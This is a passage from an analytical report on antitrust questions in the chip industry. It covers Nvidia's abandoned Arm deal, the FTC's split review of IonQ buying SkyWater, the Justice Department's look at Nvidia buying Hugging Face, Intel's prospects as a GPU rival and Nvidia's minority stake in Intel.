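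The companies also offered eight commitments. A separate Arm Licensing Company would have the sole right to license Arm's CPU technology outside China, on the same terms for everyone. Firewalls, which are rules on which employees may see which information, would keep licensees' secrets from Nvidia. Licensees would get new designs at substantially the same time as Nvidia's own engineers, with the same technical support as before.

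These commitments dealt fairly directly with refusals to license and with leaks. They did much less about the risk that Arm might never develop some features. Licensees could still advise on Arm's plans through a technical board, but Nvidia would own the company that decided which designs to fund.

Nvidia gave up the purchase in February 2022, six months before the FTC's administrative trial was due to start, and the FTC dismissed its complaint. Holly Vedova, who ran the FTC's Bureau of Competition, said it was the first vertical merger in many years that companies had abandoned during litigation. No judge ruled on the case, so it doesn't show whether the FTC's theory would have succeeded in court. Agencies in the European Union, Britain, Japan and South Korea were also cooperating with the FTC, and the companies faced opposition in more than one jurisdiction.

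Later events provide some evidence on whether Arm needed Nvidia. In December 2021 the companies told the FTC that Arm's main market, mobile devices, had become saturated and that Arm faced "significant challenges" in finding new growth. Two months later, when SoftBank and Arm announced plans to take Arm public, they forecast record revenue and profits for the year. Amazon, Google and Microsoft now use Arm-based server CPUs that they designed themselves, and Nvidia sells Arm-based CPUs alongside its GPUs as an ordinary licensee. Arm's success in data centres therefore didn't depend on the merger, although this can't show how Nvidia would have treated its competitors if it had owned Arm.

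### IonQ and its competitors' foundry

In July 2026 the FTC considered a similar problem in a much smaller market, and both commissioners explained their votes. IonQ, an American developer of quantum computers, had agreed in January to buy the chip foundry SkyWater for $1.8 billion. Quantum computers use the physics of very small particles to solve certain problems much faster than ordinary computers. Today's machines make too many errors for most practical uses, and IonQ is one of several companies competing to build a "fault-tolerant" one that corrects its errors as it runs.

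SkyWater made chips for IonQ and some of its competitors. In *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (2026), the FTC's chairman wrote that the deal would probably harm competition in two ways. IonQ could delay or deny its competitors SkyWater's services, and it could learn their technical secrets. A quantum developer works closely with its foundry on chips made for a single project, so the foundry has to know a lot about the developer's designs.

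A competitor that suddenly had to leave SkyWater could lose many months, even if another foundry was willing to take it. It would have to adapt its design to the new foundry's methods, and that foundry might be short of capacity. In a race to be first, that delay could matter more than a higher price.

But Ferguson expected the danger to be temporary. Over several years the competitors could move to other foundries, and he saw no sign that those foundries would be worse. The Department of Commerce had also announced funding for two domestic foundries that would compete with SkyWater. If IonQ owned the factory, it could test new chips more quickly and would no longer have to pay an outside supplier's profit margin.

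The other commissioner, Mark Meador, was not convinced that the deal would cause any substantial harm. In *Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador* (2026), he argued that it affected too small a share of the market, that developers could manage without SkyWater, that any problem would be short-lived, and that the government was paying for alternatives.

Meador's first reason concerned the foreclosure share, the part of a market that the merged company could cut off. Under the 2023 Merger Guidelines, he wrote, a share of 50% is presumptively substantial. Courts have usually required at least 30% or 40% in exclusive-contract cases. SkyWater had reported eight customers at the end of 2025, several of which seemed to be new that year. Meador did not give a percentage, but one of the market surveys he cited counted up to 40 developers of quantum hardware. Eight out of 40 would be 20%, which is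 below all of these thresholds.

That figure is only a rough guide, partly because it treats all developers as equally important. If the eight customers included two of the three companies closest to a fault-tolerant machine, delaying them could change which company builds one first. Some developers also make their own chips, so SkyWater's share of the work that developers send to outside foundries could be higher. Meador at least partly answered the first point, as he had seen nothing to suggest that SkyWater's other customers made up a significant part of quantum computing.

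The thresholds are not strict limits either. In a footnote, Meador cited a 1972 Supreme Court decision on Ford's purchase of a spark-plug maker. The purchase removed only about 10% of the demand for other companies' spark plugs, but the Court still found that it could substantially lessen competition because the market was concentrated and hard to enter. So a low share is less reassuring when there are few other suppliers. There are several quantum foundries, but only three companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory for AI chips. If Nvidia bought one of the larger ones, the foreclosure share could exceed 30%, and other chip designers could not do without the memory.

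Meador's second reason was that SkyWater was not a "must have". Different quantum computers need very different chips, and national laboratories, other commercial foundries and some developers' own factories could make them. Ferguson didn't really disagree about the long run, but he was more worried about a company halfway through a project at SkyWater, because an equally good foundry elsewhere would be little help to it that year.

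Meador expected such a company to protect itself by contract. A contract can set delivery dates and require confidentiality, but it is less useful against subtle delay. Work on experimental chips often runs late for honest reasons, so a customer would have trouble proving that SkyWater had delayed its job on purpose. Customers that signed before the sale may not have planned for a competitor to own their foundry.

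Meador thought IonQ would want SkyWater to keep serving everyone, since a foundry with many customers is more valuable. IonQ would weigh that against the value of delaying a competitor. A foundry's profit on one development project could be small compared with the reward for building the first useful quantum computer, so IonQ could have a strong incentive to delay a close competitor. That incentive would be weak if dozens of other companies might build one first anyway.

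Both commissioners cited the $2 billion that the Department of Commerce had announced for nine quantum companies, including the foundries of IBM and GlobalFoundries. Meador thought this spending made the harm less likely. Ferguson thought the new capacity would take several years to arrive and that IonQ's competitors needed protection until then. His argument seems stronger to the extent that customers had urgent work at SkyWater. But Meador's doubts about how much those customers mattered to the wider competition remain a serious objection.

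### The conditions that Ferguson wanted

Neither commissioner wanted to sue. Ferguson thought a complete ban was excessive for a temporary problem and doubted that the FTC would win. By one count, the agencies challenged 27 vertical mergers between 1960 and 1970. Judges then became more favourable to such mergers, especially after Robert Bork's 1978 book *The Antitrust Paradox*, and the agencies took none to trial between 1980 and 2017. Since then, Ferguson wrote, the government had brought five cases and lost all but one.

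| Deal | What competitors needed | What the companies offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T and Time Warner | Television channels | Arbitration of disputes over new terms | Government lost, 2018 |
| UnitedHealth and Change Healthcare | Protection for their insurance data | A firewall | Government lost, 2022 |
| Microsoft and Activision | Video games | Contracts to keep supplying them | Government lost, 2023 |
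| Illumina and Grail | DNA-sequencing equipment | A standard supply agreement | Government mostly won, 2023 |
| Tempur Sealy and Mattress Firm | Space in mattress shops | A reserved share of that space | Government lost, 2025 |

When a merger is vertical, courts don't presume harm from market shares, so the government has to prove the harm in detail. The companies can point to benefits such as lower costs, and they can promise not to do what the government fears. Judges have given these promises a lot of weight, even when the companies made them after the government sued. In the Illumina case, the appeals court mostly agreed with the FTC but told it to reconsider the company's supply offer.

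The count of five makes the government's position look somewhat worse than it is, because it covers only cases that a judge decided. It omits Nvidia and Arm, which abandoned their deal before trial. Companies with weak cases are more likely to settle or abandon their deals, so those that continue to a decision probably have better chances than most. Counting Nvidia and Arm as a government win would bring the record to two wins out of six, which is still not encouraging.

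Ferguson therefore preferred a settlement with a behavioural remedy, which lets a deal go ahead but restricts what the merged company may do. (A structural remedy requires it to sell part of the business.) Under the order he proposed, IonQ would have had to:

- give competitors fair and equal access to SkyWater's chips and services
- stop key employees from working on both IonQ's projects and its competitors'
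- help customers move to another foundry if they asked
- accept arbitration of disputes and an outside monitor
- protect whistleblowers, train staff in antitrust rules and tell new customers about the order
- notify the FTC before buying another foundry within a set period

Ferguson is generally sceptical of such remedies, with reason. The merged company still profits from hurting its competitors, so somebody has to watch it. A monitor can check who has access to a file, but will find it harder to judge whether an engineer gave a competitor's chip less attention than it deserved. The order's best feature was probably its help for customers switching away from SkyWater, since those who left would no longer need protection.

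Nvidia made similar promises about equal access and firewalls when it tried to buy Arm, but there was no obvious date after which licensees could do without Arm. With SkyWater, regulators would have had to supervise IonQ only until its competitors had found other foundries. A behavioural remedy therefore makes more sense for SkyWater than it did for Arm.

### Why a tie let the deal through

The FTC normally has five commissioners but had only two in July 2026. It needs a majority to sue or to adopt a settlement. Ferguson voted for the order and Meador against it, so it failed, and neither supported a lawsuit. On 28 July the FTC granted early termination, and IonQ completed the purchase that week.

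Ferguson wrote that the FTC's staff had "negotiated and secured" the order. IonQ had apparently been willing to accept conditions that it then avoided because the vote was tied. Law360's *FTC IonQ Review Unearths A Divide In Vertical Merger Remedy* (2026) points out that a full commission might still have cleared the deal. But a third commissioner would have broken the tie or might have supported a narrower order, so the result is a poor guide to what the FTC will accept in future. Ferguson added that the FTC would keep watching the industry, including the merged company.

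The review ended six months after the companies announced the deal. In *The FTC's Decision to Close Its Investigation in IonQ/SkyWater*, lawyers at WilmerHale welcome the faster pace, noting that many similarly complex deals take nine to twelve months or longer. A short review saves companies money and means the target spends less time waiting for a decision. But it may also leave commissioners with less evidence on the points that divided Ferguson and Meador, such as how far each customer's project had progressed. Law360 asks whether more investigation could have changed either commissioner's mind.

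WilmerHale also notes how often both commissioners referred to President Trump's policies on quantum computing. Commissioners have traditionally asked whether a merger might harm customers in a particular market, without relying on the president's wider aims. Public investment in new foundries is relevant to that question because it affects customers' future alternatives. A general wish for the United States to win a technological race is less helpful, and in this case it could support either vote. Ferguson wanted to protect IonQ's American competitors, while Meador thought the merger could strengthen the country's lead.

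### Nvidia and Hugging Face

The Justice Department is examining whether Nvidia could gain similar control over its competitors by buying Hugging Face. Nvidia agreed to the purchase in September 2026 for about $12.9 billion, including up to $1 billion to keep employees. More than 18 million people use the site to share over 3 million AI models and 500,000 datasets, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, the announcement by Nvidia's chief executive (Huang, 2026).

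US Department of Justice officials have asked whether Nvidia's Hugging Face deal would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to hurt competitors. This account comes from a Reuters report that relied on two unnamed people, as relayed in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). CNBC separately confirmed the inquiry but not the specific questions, according to *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (EconoTimes, 2026).

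Hugging Face doesn't make chips, but its software can affect which ones developers use. Developers who download a model often run it with Hugging Face's free software, which needs code written and tested for each type of chip. If Hugging Face supports a new chip from the start, developers can try it easily. If support arrives six months late or works badly, many will stay with Nvidia, even if the new chip is cheaper and faster. A six-month delay could determine whether a start-up with limited money succeeds.

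Hugging Face could favor Nvidia without banning other chips. It could test new models on Nvidia's chips first, make them the default, or fix faults on other chips more slowly. It might also see other chipmakers' confidential information, because a chipmaker that wants support on launch day has to share technical details beforehand. These are inferences from how the platform works, and the Justice Department has not publicly accused Nvidia of planning any of them.

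Hugging Face's software also makes it easier to use the same model on different chips, which somewhat reduces customers' dependence on CUDA. Java played a similar role in the Microsoft case, and the Justice Department could object to the purchase under the guideline on entrenching a dominant position.

Nvidia may not be able to harm other chipmakers. Developers can copy open models to another site and publish modified versions of open-source software. A company as large as AMD or Google can write its own code for popular models. But developers use Hugging Face because other developers do, so a new site would have to attract both the people who publish models and the people who download them. A small chip company probably has less power than Google to change developers' habits.

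Nvidia's incentive is also uncertain. It earns far more from chips than Hugging Face could earn from hosting models, so it could accept losing some of the platform's users if this protected its chip sales. But Nvidia also benefits from open models, because people usually run them on Nvidia chips. If developers left because they no longer trusted the site, Nvidia would have made a poor $12.9 billion investment.

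Huang promised in the announcement that customers would not have to use Nvidia's chips to build on Hugging Face or deploy models through it, and that the platform would continue to support other companies' chips and clouds. This rules out the most obvious form of foreclosure, but it gives less assurance that support for a competing chip would be as fast and as good as support for Nvidia's. Chipmakers also have no obvious way to enforce a promise made in a blog post.

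The promise could still help Nvidia in court, given how judges have treated similar commitments since 2017. Nvidia might turn it into contracts with AMD and other chipmakers before any trial. The Justice Department could instead seek a settlement with binding terms, such as a deadline for supporting new chips and a firewall around competitors' technical information. Slow support would be easier to detect than slow work at a quantum foundry, since much of the software is public and anyone can see when its developers add or fix something.

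The department is also asking about other deals, including Nvidia's purchases of Run:ai, whose software helps customers get more work out of AI chips, and SchedMD, which develops open-source software for scheduling jobs on supercomputers. Officials want to know whether Nvidia offered larger allocations of its chips to customers who also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors, according to press reports relayed by 鲍 in *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*. If the department found evidence of this, it would have a better reason to worry about the Hugging Face deal, because Nvidia would already have used its position in one product to promote another.

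*輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭* (方, 2026) reported that by 29 October the department had not publicly issued a second request or challenged the Hugging Face deal. The agencies do not usually announce second requests, so the department may have issued one privately. Nvidia and the department declined to comment on the inquiry. On 4 December EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported that the companies still expected to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027 if regulators cleared it. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the plan had not been derailed by the upheaval at Nvidia, where Huang left his post on 12 November and returned on 1 December.

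The Justice Department has no commissioners, so a tied vote can't decide this case as it did IonQ's. The head of the department's Antitrust Division, who answers to the attorney general, can decide to sue. If it sued, the department would have to persuade a federal judge despite the same record of losses in vertical cases that made Ferguson cautious.

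## Is Intel a serious future rival in GPUs?

An alliance between Nvidia and Intel harms future competition only if Intel would otherwise have challenged Nvidia. Intel already competes in graphics built into PC processors and in separate graphics cards. In AI chips for data centres, it will probably launch a new inference card in 2027, but it is a long way from challenging Nvidia's most powerful systems.

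### Graphics for PCs

Intel is strongest in built-in graphics, because nearly every PC processor it sells includes them. Intel says its Core Ultra Series 3 laptop processors have up to 12 graphics cores. Intel (2026) also announced Arc G-Series, a family of processors for handheld gaming devices, in its second-quarter results. Nvidia now has its own PC processor, RTX Spark, and Intel says it "welcomes the competition", according to TechRadar's *Diamonds, Crescents and Wildcats*.

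Intel is therefore already the largest competitor in built-in graphics. These sales would help it challenge Nvidia mostly by bringing in money. Intel bases all three kinds of product on one family of GPU designs, called Xe, and sales of PC processors help pay for it. A start-up would have to recover the whole cost of its design from AI chips.

Intel also competes today in separate graphics cards, but with only about 2% of sales. In May 2025 it added two cards for professionals and AI developers, described in Intel's *Computex* (2025). A TechRadar headline called a later model, the Arc Pro B70, "a genuine bargain for AI" because Nvidia's RTX 5090 had become so expensive. Even a company this small can put some pressure on prices if it sells to customers who can't afford the leader's cards.

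It is unclear how long Intel will stay in this business. When Intel announced its next data-centre GPU in 2025, PC Gamer's *The plot thickens as Intel announces a new data center GPU* noted that the company still hadn't mentioned Celestial, its next generation of gaming cards. Wccftech's *Intel Crescent Island GPU Unveiled* reported that the new chip's design would also appear in a consumer family, the Arc C-Series. Ten months later, TechSpot's *Intel confirms Crescent Island GPU will pack 32 Xe3P cores* (2026) still said only that this was expected.

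### Intel's record in AI chips

Intel has tried to sell large parallel processors since the 2000s, mostly without success. It shelved Larrabee in 2009. Ponte Vecchio, a much larger GPU, went into Aurora, a US government supercomputer, but never became a serious commercial alternative to Nvidia's chips.

Intel's Gaudi chips are AI accelerators with a different design from its GPUs. Intel still sells Gaudi 3, released in 2024, according to *Intel resets its AI accelerator roadmap* (Peddie, 2026). But it is moving from Gaudi to Xe GPUs, and Falcon Shores, once planned as a later product, will remain an internal development project. Wccftech linked the change of strategy to Intel's failure to meet its AI goals in data centres. Customers who adapted their code to Gaudi will have to adapt it again, and others may hesitate to invest in Intel's next chip.

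Intel is technically already a competitor in AI chips, but Gaudi 3 poses little threat to Nvidia. Intel's record supports two opposing arguments about its future. One is that a regulator should discount its roadmaps, because several of its earlier products sold poorly or never reached customers. The other is that Intel plainly wants to be in this market, since it has kept trying after so many failures, which makes it easier to believe that it would keep trying without Nvidia as a partner.

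### Crescent Island

Intel's current attempt is an inference GPU code-named Crescent Island. Two of its designers gave most of the specifications at the Hot Chips conference in August 2026 (Mohan and Jiang (2026), in *Crescent Island*). In October, Intel renamed it the GPU D-Series and published its speed and memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can read its memory.

| Feature | Crescent Island |
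|---|---|
| Processing units | 32 cores, with 256 engines for the matrix arithmetic that neural networks use |
| Memory | 160 GB on Intel's own card, up to 480 GB on cards from partners |
| Memory type | LPDDR5X, a low-power memory common in laptops |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.5 terabytes per second |
| Peak speed | 1.3 petaflops (1.3 quadrillion calculations per second) with 8-bit numbers |
| Power and cooling | 350 watts, air-cooled |
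| Connection | PCI Express, so it fits ordinary servers |

Intel's Crescent Island chip is slow by Nvidia's standards. Each GPU in Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks has a theoretical speed of 17.5 petaflops, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Crescent Island AI accelerator officially powers new GPU D-Series products*. That is about 13 times the speed of Intel's chip. Killian (2026) identifies memory capacity as the card's main selling point in *Intel GPU D-Series Turns Crescent Island Into A 1.3 PFLOPS AI Beast*.

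Mohan and Jiang's case for this design rests on how AI models have changed. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip must read from memory the parts of the model it is using. Older models used all their parameters for every token, while many newer ones use only a small fraction. Kimi K2 needs 7.5 times as much memory as Llama 2 70B, an older open model, but the chip reads 4.4 times less data for each token. A chip for the newer kind of model therefore needs a lot of memory, but the memory can be slower.

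The newer models in Intel's presentation read between 3 and 78 gigabytes for each token. Reading 1.5 terabytes per second, one card could produce at most 1,500 ÷ 3 = 500 tokens a second for a single user of the lightest model, but only 1,500 ÷ 78, or about 19, for the heaviest. These limits ignore the memory that the conversation itself takes up and techniques that produce several tokens from one reading. The card looks suitable for light models and for tasks that can wait, but poor for fast answers from heavy models.

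Intel advertises that a single card can run models of up to 300 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, such a model takes 300 GB, nearly twice what Intel's own card holds. It would fit on that card only if each parameter were compressed to half a byte, which would leave about 10 GB for everything else. The larger cards will exist only if Intel's partners decide to build them.

TechSpot expected the official launch in 2027. ServerNews' *Анонсирован Intel GPU D270, оптимизированный для инференса агентного ИИ* (2026) reported that by mid-October Intel was already sending engineering samples to server makers, cloud companies and software developers. Intel has not named these customers. *Intel’s Q3’26 financial results* (Blackwood, 2026) reports that Intel has also demonstrated Meta's open model Muse Spark Open on the D-Series. The demonstration is useful evidence that the software works,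 but it does not mean Meta has agreed to buy anything.

Intel announced Crescent Island as part of a new yearly schedule for its GPUs, according to CRN's *Intel Reveals 160-GB, Energy-Efficient Inference GPU As Part Of New Yearly Cadence*. Peddie names Jaguar Shores as the longer-term design. A yearly schedule would match Nvidia's, but Intel has yet to launch the first chip on that schedule.

### SambaNova

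Intel is also relying on another company's chip. It discussed buying SambaNova, a start-up that designs inference chips. When the talks stalled, the two signed a multi-year agreement instead, according to coverage linked in *Intel CEO* (Kovar, 2026). Mohan and Jiang list SambaNova's SN50 among the accelerators that Intel offers for data centres. Intel, SambaNova and the manufacturer Foxconn have demonstrated complete racks that Intel calls ready for production.

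The SambaNova agreement gives Intel something to sell in competition with Nvidia before its own GPU, Crescent Island, is ready. Customers don't much care who designed the accelerator, so a rack with Intel CPUs and SambaNova chips could be an alternative to Nvidia even if Crescent Island fails. But the agreement also suggests that Intel doesn't expect its own chips to meet every need. Intel can also do well without displacing Nvidia. One cloud company, Vector Core Compute, combines Intel's Xeon server CPUs and SambaNova's chips with Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs.

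### Does Intel have what it needs?

Intel has engineers who can design a working GPU, since it ships millions of GPUs inside PC processors. Its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, was hiring more senior GPU designers in June (Mujtaba, 2026, *Lip-Bu Tan Nearly Walked Away From Semiconductors*). But the company as a whole is shrinking. It had 82,300 employees in June 2026, down from 101,400 a year earlier, and the sale of most of Altera, its programmable-chip business, accounts for only about 3,000 of that drop.

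Software is a weaker point. Intel plans to support the open tools that many developers already use, so that they can run a model without writing code specifically for Intel's chip. It has been testing this software on its Arc Pro cards, and Jon Peddie Research's *Intel unveils Crescent Island GPU for the AI inference era* presents this as a way for developers to start work before the new chip arrives. The plan has a better chance in inference than in training, because a company that only runs a finished model has less code tied to CUDA. Intel would still depend on outside projects, including Hugging Face's, to fix faults on its chips promptly.

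Money is no longer Intel's main obstacle to competing in GPUs. Its revenue was flat in 2025, at $52.9 billion. In 2026, third-quarter revenue rose 21% to $16.5 billion and sales of data-centre products rose 78% to $7.3 billion, according to Xinhua's *Intel Q3 revenue rises 21 pct, net income falls 18 pct* (2026). Blackwood reports that Intel also raised $23 billion by selling new shares, more than four times what Nvidia paid for its stake.

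Intel's losses look worse than they are. It lost $11.4 billion over the first nine months of the year, according to Europa Press' *Intel se desploma hasta un 30% tras perder 11.441 millones de dólares* (2026). But that includes a non-cash loss of $13.6 billion, recorded in the first half, on shares it had set aside for the US government. Its operations brought in $7.0 billion in the second quarter and $5.1 billion in the third.

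Investors are less confident in Intel than they were in the summer. Its shares fell by nearly 29% in one day after a weak sales forecast, and shareholders have sued (Euronews, *Shareholders sue Intel after its shares plunge nearly 29%*, 2026). Intel would now find it harder to raise more money, but it can afford to finish Crescent Island.

It is less certain that Intel will give GPUs enough of that money. Kovar reports that Tan's stated priorities are CPUs and the foundry business. In October Tan told investors he was "disappointed" that Intel couldn't make enough CPUs to meet demand (Martin (2026), in *Intel’s CEO Is ‘Disappointed’ It Couldn’t Meet ‘Strong’ CPU Demand*). He blamed production problems, a shortage of a packaging material, and a fatal explosion at a factory in Israel. Intel is spending the proceeds of the share sale on more manufacturing capacity. It already has buyers for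 every extra server CPU it can make, so a GPU that might not sell is hard to justify inside the company.

Owning factories helps Intel less than it seems to. If Intel made its AI chips itself, they could compete with its CPUs for scarce capacity, and if it used TSMC, they would compete with Nvidia's chips for capacity there. Crescent Island avoids the shortage of high-bandwidth memory, but ordinary memory is also scarce. Martin reports that memory prices have raised the cost of PCs so much that Intel expects its PC sales to fall by 20% in the fourth quarter.

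Intel's biggest gap in GPUs is customer demand. The large cloud companies already buy its CPUs, so its sales staff can easily reach them, but none has announced a large order for its GPUs. In November, Intel (2026) announced a wider partnership with Microsoft on cloud infrastructure. The announcement's summary mentions packaging, Xeon processors, memory efficiency and security, but not GPUs.

### How likely is a serious challenge?

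Intel is a probable entrant in inference chips for ordinary air-cooled servers. It has working samples of its Crescent Island chip, enough money and a launch planned for 2027, which is most of what a court would look for. A US court would also consider whether Intel's entry would noticeably improve competition, and the evidence for that is weaker. Crescent Island has no known customer, so it will probably not affect what Nvidia charges. In chips for training and for the largest inference systems, Intel is a remote entrant, because its only candidate is Jaguar Shores and Intel has dropped designs at that stage before.

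The best evidence that this is too pessimistic comes from the market rather than from Intel's products. Inference is growing, newer models run well on chips with a lot of cheap memory, and AI agents need more CPUs alongside their GPUs. One executive told Martin that some data centres for agents are moving towards one CPU for every GPU. Intel could offer GPU discounts to customers who badly need its CPUs, or sell both in one server. If buyers are as eager for an alternative to Nvidia as they often say, an adequate chip from a large supplier might sell well.

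One could be more pessimistic. Intel could have told a similar story about Larrabee or Falcon Shores a year before it gave up on them, and its CPUs are now a safer investment. But customers are already testing Crescent Island, which weakens that argument.

| Product | Intel's position | What would strengthen it | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in PC graphics | Present competitor, the largest | Laptop buyers choosing Intel's graphics over an Nvidia card | PC makers switching to processors from Nvidia or AMD |
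| Separate graphics cards | Present competitor, very small | A dated new generation, and sales close to AMD's (about 1 million cards a quarter) | No new gaming cards by the end of 2027 |
| AI chips for inference | Probable entrant | A large order from a named cloud company, then a repeat order | A delay past 2027, or trials that end without orders |
| AI chips for training and the largest systems | Remote entrant | Working samples of Jaguar Shores and a commitment from a major AI lab | Cancellation of Jaguar Shores |

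An order for Intel's GPUs would have to be very large to matter. At the third quarter's rate, manufacturers ship about 15 million data-centre GPUs a year, so 1% of the market would be 150,000 cards. That many Crescent Island chips would match the combined peak speed of only about 11,000 of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs, or 155 of its 72-GPU racks. A smaller order could still matter if a customer used it to get a lower price from Nvidia.

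## Could Nvidia's stake in Intel weaken competition in GPUs?

Intel will probably launch an inference chip in 2027 and might one day challenge Nvidia's larger systems. Nvidia has owned part of Intel since December 2025, and the two companies are designing processors together. The shares should have little effect on competition. The joint processors could matter more, because they let Intel earn money from Nvidia's GPUs, and a successful Intel GPU might put that income at risk.

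### The terms of the deal

The companies signed the purchase agreement on 15 September 2025 and announced it three days later. Nvidia paid $5.0 billion for 214,776,632 new shares at $23.28 each, and the sale closed on 26 December, according to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to the US securities regulator. An analyst quoted in *Intel shares surge 30% as Nvidia announces $5 billion investment* (Lichtenberg, 2025) put the price at 6.5% below Intel's last close. The Japanese investor SoftBank had agreed in August to buy a $2 billion stake at a similar price, $23 a share.

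Nvidia's stake was about 4.4% of Intel, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia finalizes $5B purchase of Intel shares* (2025). Nvidia has since sold a quarter of it, reducing its holding from 214.8 million shares at the end of June 2026 to 161.1 million at the end of September, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia’s Filing Shows 7.7 Million More SpaceX Shares* (2026). CFi.CN's *英伟达190亿持股英特尔 释放AI长期合作信心* (2026) puts the remaining shares at about 3% of the company. Nvidia may have sold more since then, but it doesn't have to report its year-end holdings until February.

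Nvidia's investment in Intel has done very well. The full stake was worth $30 billion at the end of June, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia has $21 billion SpaceX stake, $30 billion in Intel shares* (2026). Intel's share price was about $120 on 30 September and about $54 on 17 November, according to AktienCheck's *Intel-Aktie* (2026). At the September price, the shares that Nvidia sold would have fetched $6.4 billion, more than it paid for the whole stake. At the November price, the remaining shares were worth about $8.7 billion.

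According to Intel's September *Form 8-K* (2025), Nvidia received no governance or information rights beyond those of any other shareholder. It therefore has no special right to a board seat or to see Intel's confidential plans.

In their joint announcement, published by Intel (2025), the companies promised "multiple generations" of two kinds of product:

- *Data-centre CPUs.* Intel will build custom CPUs for Nvidia, which will sell them as part of its own AI systems. They will use x86, the instruction set that Intel and AMD processors share, and connect to Nvidia's GPUs through NVLink, its fast interconnect.
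- *PC processors.* Intel will sell chips that combine its CPU with an Nvidia RTX GPU chiplet, a small chip that shares a package with others.

SiliconANGLE reported that the data-centre CPU would come first. According to a journalist's report in TechSpot's *Intel CPUs with Nvidia RTX integrated graphics*, the PC chip, code-named Serpent Lake, may arrive in early 2028.

The announcement doesn't mention Intel's own GPUs. Intel told journalists at the time that the collaboration complemented its plans and that it would continue to offer GPUs, but it didn't name specific products. Nvidia made no promise about Intel's GPUs. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters that Nvidia had largely stayed out of the part of the laptop market where the CPU and GPU come as one unit. Intel's GPU business is strongest in that part of the market.

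US regulators let the deal through in December 2025. Reuters' *Nvidia-Intel deal cleared by US antitrust agencies* (2025) cited a notice on the FTC's website that gave no details of the transaction. The Washington Examiner's *FTC clears $5 billion Nvidia-Intel deal despite antitrust concerns* pointed out that the FTC did not explain its decision, although Nvidia had an estimated 85% to 95% of the market for data-centre GPUs. The FTC's *Granting of Requests for Early Termination of the Waiting Period* states that US law requires a public notice when an agency ends a waiting period early. The law doesn't require the agency to give reasons, but the agency can choose to. Both commissioners published statements when the FTC let IonQ buy SkyWater.

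The notice came three months after the companies signed, though the first waiting period normally lasts 30 days. The companies may have filed late, or withdrawn and resubmitted their filing to give the agency more time, or the agency may have issued a second request. Each would suggest a different amount of scrutiny, and the public notice doesn't show which one happened.

### Minority stakes under Section 7

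A minority stake can violate Section 7 even if the buyer gains no control, as du Pont's stake in General Motors did. Du Pont supplied roughly two-thirds of the carmaker's paint, and the Supreme Court concluded in 1957 that du Pont owed much of this business to its shares, not only to the quality of its paint, so other paint makers had lost a fair chance to sell to the industry's largest customer. The Court also allowed the government to judge the stake by its effects at the time of the lawsuit rather than at the time of the purchase. In 1961 the Court ordered du Pont to give up the shares.

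A later case concerned a stake without votes. Dairy Farmers of America, a large cooperative, owned half of each of two dairies that competed to sell milk to schools in Kentucky and Tennessee. It gave up its voting rights in one of them, and a trial judge dismissed the government's case because the cooperative no longer controlled both. A federal appeals court reversed the dismissal in 2005, holding that a stake can violate Section 7 without control because an owner that profits from both companies may not want them to compete. However, the cooperative owned half of each dairy, which is very different from owning 3%.

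The exemption for passive investors applies only if the buyer bought the shares "solely for investment" and does not use them to reduce competition, by voting or otherwise. Nvidia would have trouble meeting the first condition because the companies announced the purchase and the joint products together. Nvidia has since sold a quarter of the shares at a large profit, as an ordinary investor might, but the exemption depends on why it bought them.

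A similar exemption from HSR notification covers buyers that hold up to 10% of a company only as an investment. The FTC has long taken the view that the company's competitors generally can't use it. Intel and Nvidia made their deal conditional on HSR clearance, so they evidently didn't rely on it.

If Nvidia lost the passive-investor exemption, the government could challenge its stake in Intel but would have to prove probable harm to competition. The 2023 Merger Guidelines describe three ways a minority stake can cause such harm: the investor may influence the other company, compete less hard because it shares in that company's profits, or gain access to sensitive information.

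### What the shares change

Nvidia has little influence over Intel as a shareholder. It has no special governance rights, and Intel's board can count on a much larger block of votes from the US government. When the government took 9.9% of Intel in August 2025, it agreed to vote those shares as the board directs, according to *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (Paisner, 2026), a lawsuit over that stake. If every shareholder voted, opponents of the board would need about 55% of the remaining shares (50 ÷ 90.1) to win. Nvidia's 3% could rarely decide a vote. If Nvidia put one of its executives on Intel's board, it would risk breaking a separate Clayton Act rule that bars the same person or company from holding seats on competitors' boards.

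The stake also changes Nvidia's financial incentives very little. Suppose a decision would earn Nvidia $300 million and cost Intel $1 billion. As a shareholder, Nvidia would bear part of Intel's loss.

| Nvidia's share of Intel | Its part of Intel's loss | Its net gain from the decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $300 million |
| 3% (recent) | $30 million | $270 million |
| 4.4% (at closing) | $44 million | $256 million |
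| 30% | $300 million | $0 |
| 100% | $1 billion | −$700 million |

If Nvidia owned all of Intel, it would reject this decision, but with a stake of 3% or 4.4% it would still go ahead. A stake that small gives Nvidia a reason to avoid only those decisions that would earn it very little compared with what they would cost Intel.

Even that small effect isn't always good for customers. They benefit if it discourages Nvidia from denying Intel something it needs to compete, but they lose if it discourages Nvidia from making GPU price cuts that would take sales from Intel.

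Economists can roughly measure the second effect with a version of the HHI that Daniel O'Brien and Steven Salop published in 2000 to account for partial ownership. If one company holds a fraction β of another and has no say in how it is run, the index rises by β times the product of their market shares. Nvidia has about 89% of separate graphics card sales and Intel about 2%, so a 4.4% stake adds 0.044 × 89 × 2, or about 8 points. A 3% stake adds about 5. The agencies presume harm only when the increase is above 100 points, and a full merger would add 356.

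In the same model, a 4.4% stake would add about 4,050 points if it let Nvidia dictate Intel's decisions, far more than a full merger would. This is because Nvidia could make Intel cancel a profitable GPU and keep the whole benefit, while other shareholders bore more than 95% of the loss. Nvidia's shares give it nothing close to that control, so the lack of governance rights is probably the most reassuring term in the deal.

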